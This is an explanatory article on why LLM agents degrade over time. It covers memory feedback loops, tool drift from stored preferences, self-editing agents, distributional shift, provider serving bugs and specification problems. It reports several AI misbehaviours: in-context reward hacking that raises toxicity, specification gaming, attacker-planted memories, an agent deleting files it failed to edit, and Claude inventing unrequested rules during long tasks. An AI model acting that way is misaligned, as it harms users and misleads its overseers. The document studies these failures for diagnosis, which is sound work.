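Many agents store completed tasks as examples and look up the most similar ones when a new task arrives. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that the more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. The paper calls this *experience-following*. It helps when the stored output is right but does harm when that output is wrong.

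The experiments used three agents: one answered questions about hospital records by writing code, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks on networks of connected devices. Each started with 100 or 180 examples and handled between 1,200 and 2,392 tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right under different rules for adding its own work to memory.

| What the agent stored | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
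|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 17 | 41 | 60 |
| Everything | 13 | 32 | 60 |
| Work that a language model approved | 31 | 37 | 61 |
| Work that matched the known correct answer | 39 | 51 | 63 |

On hospital records and driving, the agent did worse when it stored everything than when it stored nothing. To check whether bad examples caused this, the researchers let the driving agent retrieve the same examples but replaced its stored outputs with correct ones. Performance improved at once, and when the agent stored everything, the gap between the two versions widened during the run. This is good evidence of a loop, because the two versions differed only in the agent's own past errors.

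Filtering what enters memory lowers $R$, but it is only as good as the judge. The best results in the table depend on comparing each output with a known answer, which a deployed agent rarely has. Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting stored examples that had led to poor results. With correct answers as the standard, this raised the network agent's accuracy from 63 to 68 per cent. With a language model as the judge, it lowered accuracy from 61 to 53 per cent, partly because the judge could discard useful examples. (All these figures come from agents running on GPT-4o-mini, though Xiong and colleagues saw experience-following in larger models too.)

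### Why deleting a bad lesson may not remove it

Agents that draw general lessons from their work can recreate an error after someone has deleted it. Suppose the database assistant adopts the rule that the newer of two duplicate records is always correct. It merges 40 pairs of records this way and logs each merge as completed. An engineer then finds and deletes the rule. When the assistant next reviews its logs for lessons, it finds 40 completed merges that all kept the newer record, and writes the same rule again.

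In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this *error reproduction*. They tested three models on three benchmarks. In seven of the nine combinations, agents that could retrieve both lessons and raw records did worse than agents that could retrieve only raw records. This result fits error reproduction but does not prove it, because lessons and records shared the same limited space, so the lessons may have displaced useful records. The more direct evidence is also limited, because it consists of associations between faulty lessons and similar ones that appeared later.

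Wang and colleagues' remedy is to store no lessons. The agent keeps its records, works out guidance for each task when it needs it and discards the guidance afterwards. This approach had the highest success rate in seven of the nine combinations. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that bad guidance can still shape a record that the agent consults later.

### True memories applied to the wrong task

An accurate memory can still cause an agent to make mistakes. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *memory-induced tool drift* for cases in which irrelevant personal preferences change the settings an agent chooses when it calls a tool. For example, a user might mention that she skims novels because she hates waiting. Months later, she asks the agent to merge a large product catalogue, and it sets the validation option to "quick" instead of "comprehensive".

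They wrote 105 scenarios that pair preferences from private life with professional tasks in fields such as health care, finance and law. Each scenario has a set of critical settings. The researchers counted the share of these that moved towards a worse value than the model chose without any memory, first with neutral memories ($r_n$) and then with biased ones ($r_b$). The drift is the difference:

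$$\Delta = r_b - r_n$$

Across eight models, $r_n$ ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 and $r_b$ from 0.38 to 0.83. Subtracting $r_n$ excludes any harm that comes merely from having memories in the context.

These rates don't measure how often the problem occurs in practice, because the researchers revised each scenario up to four times to make GPT-5.2 drift as much as possible, and some memories shared words with the settings they were meant to influence. When the researchers instead gave the models biased memories from other scenarios, without the shared words, drift fell from 0.74 to 0.63 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.43 to 0.18 for GPT-5.4. A scan of 6,062 publicly listed tools flagged 10 per cent as having vulnerable settings. The researchers could produce drift in 42 of 50 sampled flagged tools, compared with 3 of 50 unflagged ones. One example was a setting that decides whether a software project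 is private or public.

Such a failure is self-generated if the agent itself removed the context. Dabas and colleagues found that memory systems often rewrite a remark about private life as a general instruction, so that "always took the cheapest flight on holiday" becomes "prefers the cheapest option". The agent's own edit then causes the later failure. If the model receives the user's words unaltered and still misapplies them, the new information came from outside, and the trigger is a change. Neither case is a loop unless the agent also stores the bad setting as an example for next time.

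Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories lowered its $r_b$ from 0.50 to 0.33, still far above the neutral rate of 0.07. A separate filter removed every biased memory in the benchmark, where private and professional matters never overlap. In 50 harder cases, it kept only 61 per cent of the relevant memories and let through 10 per cent of the irrelevant ones. Dabas and colleagues suspect that training rewards models for personalising their work and rarely penalises them for doing so inappropriately.

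### Testing whether one memory caused a change

When an agent retrieves several memories before a bad action, reading them may not reveal which one was responsible. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen et al., 2026) describes an airline-booking agent that retrieved five memories. One looked suspicious but was harmless, so rewriting it would have changed nothing. Another looked routine but contained an attacker's payment address.

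Their test is a more exact version of the reruns that the classification here relies on:

1. Restore the agent, its tools and its surroundings to the moment before the action.
2. Rewrite one memory to remove the suspected instruction, but keep its harmless facts.
3. Run the original and the altered version to the end of the task, with the same model and the same random seed.
4. Record whether the rewrite changed the next action, prevented a successful attack, prevented a violation of policy or rescued a failed task.

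The researchers repeated each comparison three times and accepted the majority result. Removing only the suspected instruction is better than deleting the whole memory, because the task might fail without a harmless fact that was also stored there.

Each retrieved memory needs its own rerun of the rest of the task, which is too slow while an agent is working, so Pan and colleagues used the results to train a smaller model that estimates each memory's risk in advance. With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent and a threshold that wrongly flagged 10 per cent of harmless memories, the smaller model caught 55 to 73 per cent of harmful ones, depending on the benchmark. On the hardest benchmark, about 41 in every 1,000 memories were harmful. The model would catch about 23 of those and also flag 96 harmless ones, so roughly four out of five flagged memories would be harmless.

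Rewriting one memory at a time also misses the cause when several memories lead to the same failure. The database assistant at the start of this section has five notes implying that Olsen approves deletions. If an engineer corrects any one of them, the assistant will probably still make the same deletion because of the other four, and the test will wrongly rule out each note in turn. To find the cause, the engineer would have to correct related notes together. Pan and colleagues evaluated DriftGuard only on memories that attackers had planted, which count as a change trigger, so its accuracy on an agent's own mistakes is unknown.

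### Loops through the world

An agent's actions can also mislead it by altering the data it later learns from. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) introduced the term *performative prediction* for predictions that influence the outcomes they are about. If $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that results from using a predictor with settings $\theta$, they call the settings $\theta^*$ *performatively stable* when

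$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta^*)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on each observation $z$. In words, the predictor is the best possible one for the data that its own use produces. It need not be a good predictor of anything else.

For example, suppose a bakery's customers want 80 loaves on half of all days and 120 on the other half. An agent forecasts demand, bakes that many loaves, and revises its forecast once a month to match average sales. It starts with the correct average of 100. On busy days the bakery sells out at 100, so average sales are $(80 + 100)/2 = 90$, and the agent lowers its forecast to 90. The next month's average is $(80 + 90)/2 = 85$. Each month, the forecast moves halfway towards 80, where it stabilises because the bakery then sells 80 loaves every day. The forecast now matches the sales log, but the bakery loses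 an average of 20 sales a day, up from 10 in the first month.

Comparing a fresh copy of the agent with the long-running one would not reveal this loop, because the fresh copy would read the same sales log and also bake 80 loaves. Testers would conclude that the world had changed, when in fact the agent had changed its own data. Reversing the effects of the agent's actions would expose the problem. If the bakery made 120 loaves a day for a few weeks, the log would show the demand that the smaller batches had hidden.

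In 2024, Alexander Pan and colleagues described *in-context reward hacking*, in which an agent uses feedback to get better at an objective and causes harmful side effects in the process. In their best-known example, an agent writes social media posts to attract attention. It looks at how earlier posts performed and makes the next ones more controversial, which raises both engagement and toxicity. The agent learns only through its context. The feedback loop makes the harm grow over time, but the underlying fault is an objective that rewards attention and ignores toxicity.

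### Agents that edit themselves

Some agents can change their own instructions, tools or even weights to improve. Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, call such changes *misevolution* when they take an agent in an unintended and harmful direction. They distinguish changes to the model, memory, tools and workflow.

Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, divides a self-modifying agent into five layers and asks how hard each is to supervise. The proposed score for this, called governance load, is

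$$g = \frac{\mu\, c\,(1-r)}{o + \varepsilon}$$

where $\mu$ is how often the layer changes, $c$ how strongly it affects the rest of the agent, $r$ how easily people can reverse a change and $o$ how easily they can observe one. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero.

| Layer | How people can inspect it | Illustrative load |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, which gives the model its basic abilities | Only through behaviour | 0.07 |
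| Later training in how to behave | Only through behaviour | 0.08 |
| Self-description, such as a file about the agent's character | Directly, by comparing versions | 0.02 |
| Memory | Contents are readable, but their influence is unclear | 0.61 |
| Changes to the weights during use | Hardly at all, except through behaviour | 0.90 |

Tallam chose the input values to illustrate the idea, so the loads are not measurements. Their order is still plausible. A self-description may change more often than anything else, but people can read it and restore an old version. Memory changes less often, but the effects of a change are much harder to predict.

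The layers also affect one another. An agent with a new self-description does different work, and that work enters its memory. If an engineer later restores the old description, the memories formed under the new one remain. Tallam calls this *hysteresis*, a term from physics for an effect that outlasts its cause.

### A small experiment on undoing a self-edit

Tallam tested this with an agent running on gpt-4.1-mini. Its original self-description told it to be careful and to acknowledge uncertainty, and an edited version told it to be brief and decisive. Another model, gpt-4.1, scored how strongly the agent's answers showed the edited style. The average was 2.0 with the original description and 7.0 with the edited one. It was also 7.0 after the agent had built up memories under the edited description. When Tallam then restored the original description but kept the memories, the score fell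 only to 5.4. The hysteresis ratio is the share of the shift that remained:

$$H = \frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = 0.68$$

About two-thirds of the change remained after the reversal. But the averages come from only five tasks, such as deciding whether to deploy an urgent software fix, and from the judgement of a single model. Tallam presents the experiment as a proof of concept.

A more serious doubt is that if the agent later gives brief, decisive answers, it may simply be doing what its users asked. While it was building up its memories, users repeatedly asked it for speed and confidence, and it could store those requests. To show that the self-edit mattered, the experiment would need an agent that kept its original description throughout and met the same users. If that agent also scored 5.4, the edit would have had no lasting effect.

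A later pilot avoided some of these problems. It used two models from different companies, gpt-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with ten tasks and three runs of each. Tallam measured how far each answer had moved from the original agent's answer to the same task, instead of asking a model to judge. The memory was a fixed set of 50 short technical questions and answers, with no requests for speed. Using a meaning-based measure, the ratio was 0.78 for gpt-4o-mini and 0.80 for Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures are not comparable with the earlier 0.68, because they measure distance in any direction rather than movement towards the edited style.

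The high ratios are weaker evidence than they seem. For gpt-4o-mini, answers were about as far from the original after the reversal (0.149) as they were with the edited description and no memory (0.153). For Claude Haiku 4.5, they were further away after the reversal (0.145 against 0.130). Adding 50 items to a model's context may change its answers regardless of the description, and the pilot had no condition that could separate this effect from a lasting effect of the edit. The pilot also did not test the mechanism by which a self-edit was supposed to persist, because the agent had not written the memories and they did not depend on the edited description.

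An engineer can always return an agent with frozen weights to its baseline behaviour, apart from random variation, by restoring the original description and clearing the memory. The model then receives exactly the same input as at the start. Any change in behaviour that persists after a partial reversal must therefore come from the text that remains. Tallam has planned a study of 2,700 responses to test whether the content of that text matters or only its presence. One condition clears the memory, and another replaces it with irrelevant text of the same length.

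## Changes in the world, tools and model, and distributional shift

An agent with an accurate memory and no earlier mistakes can still start to fail because something outside it changes, such as the meaning of a word or the servers that run its model. Many of these failures are examples of *distributional shift*, a mismatch between testing and use. Depending on what counts as the agent's input, every failure that emerges over time is arguably a distributional shift by definition.

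### Three kinds of shift

In statistics the term has an exact meaning. Let $x$ be what a system sees, $y$ the correct answer, and $p(x,y)$ the probability of meeting the two together. There is a shift between an earlier time 0 and a later time 1 if

$$p_0(x,y) \neq p_1(x,y)$$

Since $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y\mid x) = p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, the change can enter in different places. In 2012 Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed a common vocabulary for the main cases:

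- **Covariate shift:** $p(x)$ changes, but $p(y\mid x)$ stays the same.
- **Label shift** (their term is prior probability shift): $p(y)$ changes, but $p(x\mid y)$ stays the same.
- **Concept shift:** $p(y\mid x)$ changes. In the strict version, $p(x)$ stays the same.

Suppose the database assistant examines 1,000 pairs of similar customer records and calls a pair a duplicate whenever both records have the same email address. These invented numbers show how that rule performs at deployment and after each kind of shift.

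| | Same address, duplicate | Same address, different people | Different address, duplicate | Different address, different people | Correct | Wrong among pairs it calls duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At deployment | 450 | 150 | 50 | 350 | 80% | 25% |
| Covariate shift | 600 | 200 | 25 | 175 | 77.5% | 25% |
| Label shift | 90 | 270 | 10 | 630 | 72% | 75% |
| Concept shift | 150 | 450 | 50 | 350 | 50% | 75% |

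In the covariate shift, more pairs share an address, but three in four of those pairs are still duplicates. The rule remains the best one available, and accuracy falls only because there are more of these pairs, which are harder to classify.

In the label shift, a new sign-up form prevents most duplicates, and their share drops from 50 to 10 per cent. Duplicates and pairs that belong to different people each look as they did before, but duplicates are now so few that most pairs with a shared address are false alarms. In the concept shift, the company starts letting family members open separate accounts under one address, so the same evidence supports a different conclusion.

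After either the label shift or the concept shift, the assistant is wrong about three-quarters of the pairs it calls duplicates, so an engineer could not tell from those mistakes alone which shift had occurred. The share of pairs with the same address is more informative, because it falls from 60 to 36 per cent after the label shift but stays at 60 per cent after the concept shift.

If she has good reason to think that only the share of duplicates, $q$, has changed, she can solve $0.9q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.36$ and get $q = 0.1$ without checking any pairs. After a concept shift, though, somebody has to check new pairs to find out what a shared address now means.

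### Shift for a system that acts

In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues listed robustness to distributional shift among five practical problems in AI safety. They gave the example of a cleaning robot whose methods, learned in an office, might be dangerous in a factory. They were especially worried that a system in unfamiliar surroundings might be confident but wrong.

The statistical definitions assume a system that gives one answer at a time. An agent's actions also affect what it sees next, so there are more places for a change to occur. Researchers who model agents usually separate three parts of the environment, and each can shift:

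- **Observations**, or how a given state of the world looks to the agent. A supplier renames a field, so the same records look different.
- **Transitions**, or what an action does. The delete command used to move a record to a recycling folder, and now it erases the record at once.
- **Rewards**, or how good a result is. The company's lawyers decide that old duplicates must stay on file, so a successful deletion becomes a mistake.

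Yin and Du (2026), in *GLOVE*, give a definition for agents that rely on stored experience. Let $Q_t(\cdot \mid s,a)$ be the probabilities of the possible results when the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ at time $t$. A stored experience from an earlier time $t_i$ is affected by drift if

$$Q_{t_i}(\cdot \mid s_i,a_i) \neq Q_t(\cdot \mid s_i,a_i)$$

Yin and Du use "drift" for a change in the environment, not in the agent's behaviour, after which the same action in the same situation no longer has the same results. This resembles concept shift, with the situation and action in place of $x$ and the result in place of $y$. Their definition excludes covariate shift, because an agent in a new situation has no outdated memory of it to correct.

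### Visible and hidden changes

Yin and Du let agents build up memories in one version of an environment and then changed the environment. In WebShop, a simulated online shop that was one of their environments, they made a visible change and a hidden one. In the visible change, clicking "Buy Now" opened an advertising page where only one of several buttons led back to the purchase, and the researchers changed which one. An agent could notice this because its old choice now led somewhere else. In the hidden change, "warm color" came to mean red instead of yellow, but the pages and instructions stayed the same, so an agent could detect the change only from its score.

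The table shows results for agents running on GPT-4o, with 20 rounds per condition. Results for the visible change are success rates in per cent, and results for the hidden change are scores out of 100.

| Agent | Visible: before | Visible: after first change | Visible: after second change | Hidden: before | Hidden: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 15 | 5 | 0 | 82.5 | 87.5 |
| Plain memory | 85 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 75 |
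| Plain memory with GLOVE | 85 | 85 | 95 | 97.5 | 93.8 |

In the hidden case, plain memory raised the score by 17.5 points before the change and lowered it by 12.5 points after. After the change, a fresh copy of the agent would score 87.5 and a long-running one 75. The new meaning of "warm color" triggered this gap, though it could look like damage from accumulated memory. The memory was correct when the agent wrote it, no summary had shortened it, and nothing had crowded it out. Testers would discover the trigger by restoring the old meaning, after which the long-running copy should do well again.

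GLOVE, short for Global Verifier, is a module that checks an agent's memories against what happens now. It works in three steps:

1. After each action, compare the result with the stored results of the same action in the same situation.
2. If the new result was rare or absent in memory several times in a row, repeat the action and record what happens.
3. Replace the old records with the new ones.

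How often the agent must repeat the action depends on how predictable the environment is. If an action always has the same result, one repetition is enough. If there are $K$ possible results, Yin and Du show that it is sufficient to repeat the action

$$\alpha \geq \frac{2\,(K\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta))}{\varepsilon^2}$$

times to estimate their probabilities with a total error of at most $\varepsilon$ and a confidence of $1-\delta$. With two possible results, an error of 0.2 and 95 per cent confidence, that is 220 repetitions. The bound is cautious, but it illustrates why the method suits simulations better than a real shop, where nobody wants 220 test orders. For actions that are costly or impossible to undo, GLOVE instead sets the doubtful memory aside and waits for evidence to turn up in later work. In one test this delayed recovery from episode 26 to episode 32 after a first change, and from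 episode 45 to 54 after a second.

In FrozenLake, a small grid in which the agent has to avoid holes, one agent kept avoiding a hole after it was gone. The first change to the map meant that stepping down at a certain point led into a hole, and the second made that step safe again. The agent, running on Qwen3-30B, kept only the latest result of each move. In 381 moves after the second change, it never tried the step, so it never got the evidence that would have corrected its memory. A change in the world caused the original problem, but the agent's own caution made it persist. Five of the six simple rules for updating memory that the researchers tried produced no successes in 20 episodes. The sixth, which discarded memories at regular intervals, produced seven, and GLOVE produced 15.

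Much of the evidence comes from single series of 20 rounds, but the researchers repeated one FrozenLake comparison ten times. In that comparison, GLOVE raised the success rate of plain memory from 0 to 75 per cent. They also tested a small robot that had memorised the position of a blue block. When they swapped the blue block with a green one, the robot kept returning to the old position unless GLOVE corrected its memory.

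Yin and Du acknowledge that no method that learns from experience can detect a change that affects neither the results nor the feedback the agent receives. For example, a customer who wanted a red coat and got a yellow one may shop elsewhere next time without reporting the mistake.

### The San Francisco power cut

A shift can also cause a system to fail even if it handles each individual case correctly. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Fortune (2025) reported that many of Waymo's self-driving taxis then blocked streets. Some stopped in the middle of intersections, and Waymo suspended its service.

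According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat an intersection as a four-way stop when the traffic light is out, and they crossed more than 7,000 such intersections during the outage that Saturday. But a car sometimes requests a confirmation check before it proceeds. So many cars requested one at the same time that a backlog formed, and some had to wait long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

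Such a system can fail abruptly. Suppose a service can answer ten requests a minute and normally receives two, so nobody waits. If an outage raises the number received to 15, the backlog grows by five a minute. After an hour, 300 requests are waiting and the newest will wait half an hour, although the service handles each request as quickly and accurately as before.

For an individual car this was a covariate shift, since dark traffic lights were familiar but had become far more common. The failure arose because the whole fleet went through the shift together and depended on the same source of answers. Testing one car at one dark light would not have revealed it, nor would comparing a new car with an old one, because both would have joined the same queue for answers.

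This is a case of late exposure, because a change in the world exposed a fault in a protocol that had been in place for years without doing harm. Waymo says it is adapting the protocol to its "current scale", which suggests that the growth of the fleet contributed. The company's main technical remedy was an update that gives cars information about regional outages so they can cross more decisively.

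The account leaves some doubt about how much of the disruption the backlog caused, because Waymo does not give the number of requests, the length of the delays or the number of cars that got stuck. Videos confirm that cars stopped but don't show why.

### Changes in how a provider runs the model

The operator of an agent often rents its model from another company and cannot see when that company changes something. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that the share of its programs that ran exactly as delivered had fallen from 52 to 10 per cent. This was at least partly because the June version put formatting marks around the code. An agent that ran this output directly would have failed more often, even if the code itself was no worse.

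Faults in the provider's software can also change a model's output without changing its weights. This software sends each request to a server, runs the calculation on the provider's chips and chooses the next token from the model's probabilities. In the formula at the start, $a_t \sim f_W(\dots)$, these faults alter $f$ but not $W$. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults that overlapped in August and September of that year.

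The first was a routing error. From 5 August, about 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer contexts. On 29 August, a routine change to Anthropic's load balancing raised that share, which peaked at 16 per cent in one hour two days later. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message misrouted.

If each request had independently had a 0.8 per cent chance of being misrouted, an agent making 50 requests in a session would have had a 33 per cent chance of at least one misrouted request. But a user whose request reached the wrong server usually stayed on it for later requests. Misrouting was therefore concentrated in fewer sessions, so one user could have repeated problems while a colleague noticed nothing.

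The second fault began on 25 August. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic rolled back the change on 2 September.

The third began when Anthropic's engineers repaired an earlier problem. In 2024 they had noticed that the most probable token was sometimes dropped from consideration, because parts of the calculation used different numerical precision and produced different results for which token was most probable. They added a workaround that December. In late August 2025 they corrected the precision and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding an unrelated bug that sometimes made a fast method of finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results.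 As with the Patriot missile system, an improvement to one part of the software exposed a weakness elsewhere.

This last bug was what software engineers call a Mandelbug. It appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were switched on.

Anthropic took weeks to trace the complaints to their causes. Its benchmarks were noisy and did not show the decline, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Each fault also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports together looked like random variation.

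### When a decline has several causes

Later investigations also found mixtures of causes. In the autumn of 2025 users complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was getting worse. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that a team at OpenAI spent a week on the question and found no single large fault. It found several smaller ones, and they belong to different trigger classes:

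- Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a sampling bug made the model switch languages in mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions. Both are problems in running the model, and come under change.
- More sessions were using compaction, and tests showed that performance fell with the number of compactions in a session. The trigger is accumulation.
- When the agent failed to edit a file, it sometimes deleted the file and tried to create it again. If something interrupted it in between, the file was gone. The trigger is self-generated.

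Users had also begun to connect more external tools to the agent, which changed the conditions of use. The finding about compaction is the least certain explanation, because the report includes no figures or information on whether sessions with more compactions also involved harder tasks.

A change from outside can also make an agent forgetful, which is a typical symptom of accumulation. Claude Code became forgetful when a bug kept deleting its earlier reasoning, even though its history had not outgrown any limit. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the deletions began with a faulty update and ended when engineers corrected its code, so the trigger was a change.

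The same report describes a deliberate trade-off. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning level from high to medium because long pauses made the program seem frozen. In its tests, the medium setting had given only slightly worse results with much less waiting. Users disagreed with the trade-off, and the company reversed it on 7 April. A notice in the program had explained the new setting, but most people left it unchanged, so announcing a change does not ensure that operators will respond to it.

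Small declines are hard to find even for a company that controls the whole system. The instruction to write shorter answers passed several weeks of testing, and a 3 per cent drop appeared only later, on one test in a wider set. At the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power, detecting a fall in success rate from 60 to 57 per cent takes about 4,200 independent runs of each version.

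People outside Anthropic have less control but plenty of session records. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had moved from reading first to editing first. Anthropic's explanation fits the symptoms she described but does not confirm all her claims.

A new model may have habits that nobody intended. *The Goblin Incident* (Vaughan, 2026) summarises OpenAI's explanation of why its models had begun to mention goblins. Training had rewarded such words in a "nerdy" personality that accounted for 2.5 per cent of traffic, and the habit spread to answers without that personality. OpenAI could not retrain GPT-5.5 in time, so it added an instruction to Codex not to talk about goblins. This counts as drift but hardly as degradation, though a more harmful habit could spread from one use of a model to another in the same way.

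Changes by the provider can also make a failure of another class happen sooner. In July 2026 Codex reduced the context available to GPT-5.6 Sol from 372,000 tokens to 272,000, according to Vaughan (2026). A job that needed 300,000 tokens would have fitted before the change but would now require compaction, which could lose a rule. If the reduction took effect during such a job, it would be the trigger. For jobs that started afterwards, the trigger would be the growing history, and the smaller limit would be a contributing condition.

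Some changes are deliberate but invisible in use. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, which stated that certain safeguards "will not be visible to the user". These safeguards made the model less effective at research on language models, for example by modifying the user's prompt. Anthropic withdrew them on 10 June 2026, two days after introducing them. An operator who moved a research agent to Fable 5 in those two days could have seen its work get worse without being able to trace the cause from its output.

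### Is every late failure a distributional shift?

The argument that every late failure is a distributional shift can be put precisely. Suppose an agent responds to input $x$ with action $a$ with probability $f(a\mid x)$, and a standard gives that action the score $u(a,y)$ when the correct answer is $y$. Its average score at time $t$ is

$$A_t = \sum_{x,y} p_t(x,y) \sum_a f(a\mid x)\,u(a,y)$$

A late failure means that $A_t$ has fallen against a fixed standard, so $u$ is unchanged. If the model is frozen, $f$ is unchanged too, so the fall must come from a change in $p_t(x,y)$, which is distributional shift.

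The reasoning is valid, but it assumes that $f$ really is fixed and that $x$ contains everything that varies from one call to the next. Faults in serving a model violate the assumption about $f$. While Anthropic's servers were dropping the most probable token, a user could send exactly the same request as the week before and get a worse answer. A new model also replaces $f$. These failures are not distributional shifts on any reading of $x$, so the claim is false in its general form. (A fault of this kind may cause a shift a moment later. Tibo describes the output of the Codex sampling bug as "out-of-distribution for the model", because the model had to continue from text it would rarely have produced.)

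For the remaining failures, the claim holds if $x$ includes the agent's memory and context, but not otherwise. In session 5 of the database case, the context contained the rule about Olsen, and in session 6 it did not, so the inputs differed. A context full of wrong sums is likewise a different input from one full of correct sums, so the claim also covers the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found.

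But the label "distributional shift" covers nearly every case, so it gives an engineer little help in choosing a repair. A common remedy for distributional shift is to train the model on examples from the new distribution. In the database case, the summary that listed 412 duplicates and named deletion as the next step was ordinary text, and deleting was a reasonable response to it. No training can teach a model to read a rule that is missing from its input. Training could teach the agent to ask before any large deletion, but that would not help when the missing rule is a spending limit.

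The broad definition of distributional shift covers shifts that come from outside, from a growing history and from the agent's own output. Dividing it along those lines would be accurate, but it would only rename the three trigger classes.

The alternative is to let $x$ include only what reaches the agent from outside: instructions, users' messages, the tools and what the agent observes of the world. Memory then belongs to the agent, and its rule for acting becomes

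$$f_t(a\mid x) = f(a\mid x, M_t)$$

which can change although the weights do not. On this reading there was no distributional shift in the database case. The operator, the task and the database were the same as the day before, and the correct action was still to ask Olsen. What had changed was $M_t$, and that is also where the repair has to be made.

A more recent complaint shows the practical difference. In Infobae's *Claude no sabotea el trabajo* (2026), an Anthropic executive responds to users who suspected Claude of obstructing their long machine-learning projects. He attributes part of the problem to excessive caution, saying that Claude may make up extra rules during a long task and keep them when they no longer serve the request. The article gives no measurements to support this explanation, which comes only from the company. If it is right, an engineer who looked for a shift in the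 users' requests might find none. Anthropic's temporary advice was to have Claude review its added rules and drop those it no longer needed, which acts directly on the self-generated text.

Even on the narrow reading, some accumulation and self-generated failures involve a shift. For example, Yue's move from a test inbox to a far larger real one was a covariate shift. An agent's actions can also change the data it later receives, as in performative prediction. In the bakery example, 80 sales in a day at first meant that customers wanted 80 loaves. Once the agent bakes only 80, 80 sales may mean that customers wanted 120, which is a concept shift caused by the agent.

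The narrow reading is therefore better for diagnosis, while the broad one is useful for designing tests. Developers who test an agent only with short, clean contexts are sampling from a different distribution than the agent will encounter after a month of work. The following table is a synthesis that uses the narrow reading in the first three columns of shifts and the broad one in the last.

| Trigger | Covariate shift | Label shift | Concept shift | If memory and context count as input |
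|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Not required, though a larger inbox can fill the context sooner | Not required | Not required | Covariate shift if the context grows longer or more crowded, and concept shift if a rule still applies but is missing from the text |
| Self-generated | Possible: the agent deletes a file, and later searches come back empty | Possible: after the agent's own clean-up, few duplicates remain | Possible: smaller batches change what the bakery's sales figures mean | Covariate shift, as the agent's mistakes fill its context |
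| Change in the world, tools or instructions | Possible: dark traffic lights become common | Possible: a new form prevents most duplicates | Possible: "warm color" comes to mean red | The same shifts, plus memories that have gone out of date |
| Change in the model or the software that serves it | None | None | None | None at first, but faulty output may then enter the context |

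## When the specification is wrong, out of date or lost

Judging whether an agent has got worse requires a standard of correct work. The agent usually receives that standard as a *specification*, a stated description of what it should do, which in practice is spread across a system message, users' requests, settings and stored preferences. An agent may follow all of it and still do something nobody wanted.

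Avizienis and colleagues say a service can fail either because it does not comply with its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe the system's function. They define failure by the function rather than the specification, so a system can meet its specification exactly and still fail. The fault in the specification may be an omission, or something wrongly included, such as an unwarranted assumption or an inconsistency. People sometimes recognise such a failure only from its consequences, which is one reason Avizienis and colleagues call failures "subjective and disputable". If the database operator had never typed her rule about Olsen, she and the software's supplier could have argued about whether an assistant told to remove duplicates was wrong to remove them.

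### Specification, robustness and assurance

In 2018 Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same categories in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. Researchers working on specification try to make a system's behaviour match its designers' intentions. Those working on robustness try to keep the system within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, and those working on assurance try to ensure that human operators can analyse and understand it.

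The first two overlap in this wording, because a system that behaves dangerously in an unfamiliar setting also departs from its designers' intentions. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives a sharper test. Let $R$ be the reward the agent observes and $R^*$ a score, hidden from the agent, for what its designers want. Any failure is a robustness problem if $R = R^*$, whereas the agent faces a specification problem if $R \neq R^*$.

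In one of their simulated worlds, a box stands between an agent and its goal. $R$ rewards the agent for reaching the goal quickly. $R^*$ also deducts 5 points if the agent leaves the box against a wall and 10 if it leaves the box in a corner, because it cannot then move the box back. Both learning algorithms tested earned a high reward and ignored where they left the box. In another world, $R$ and $R^*$ were identical, but the test environment differed from the training environment, and the agents sometimes ran straight at a pool of lava. Only the first failure calls for a better description of the task.

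### Specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation

An agent can pursue the wrong goal competently under either heading. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its subject as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In its example, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm earned the reward by turning the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking anything.

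*Goal misgeneralisation* can occur even when the specification is right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game that rewards the agent only for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided enemies and obstacles skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, with no change to the reward.

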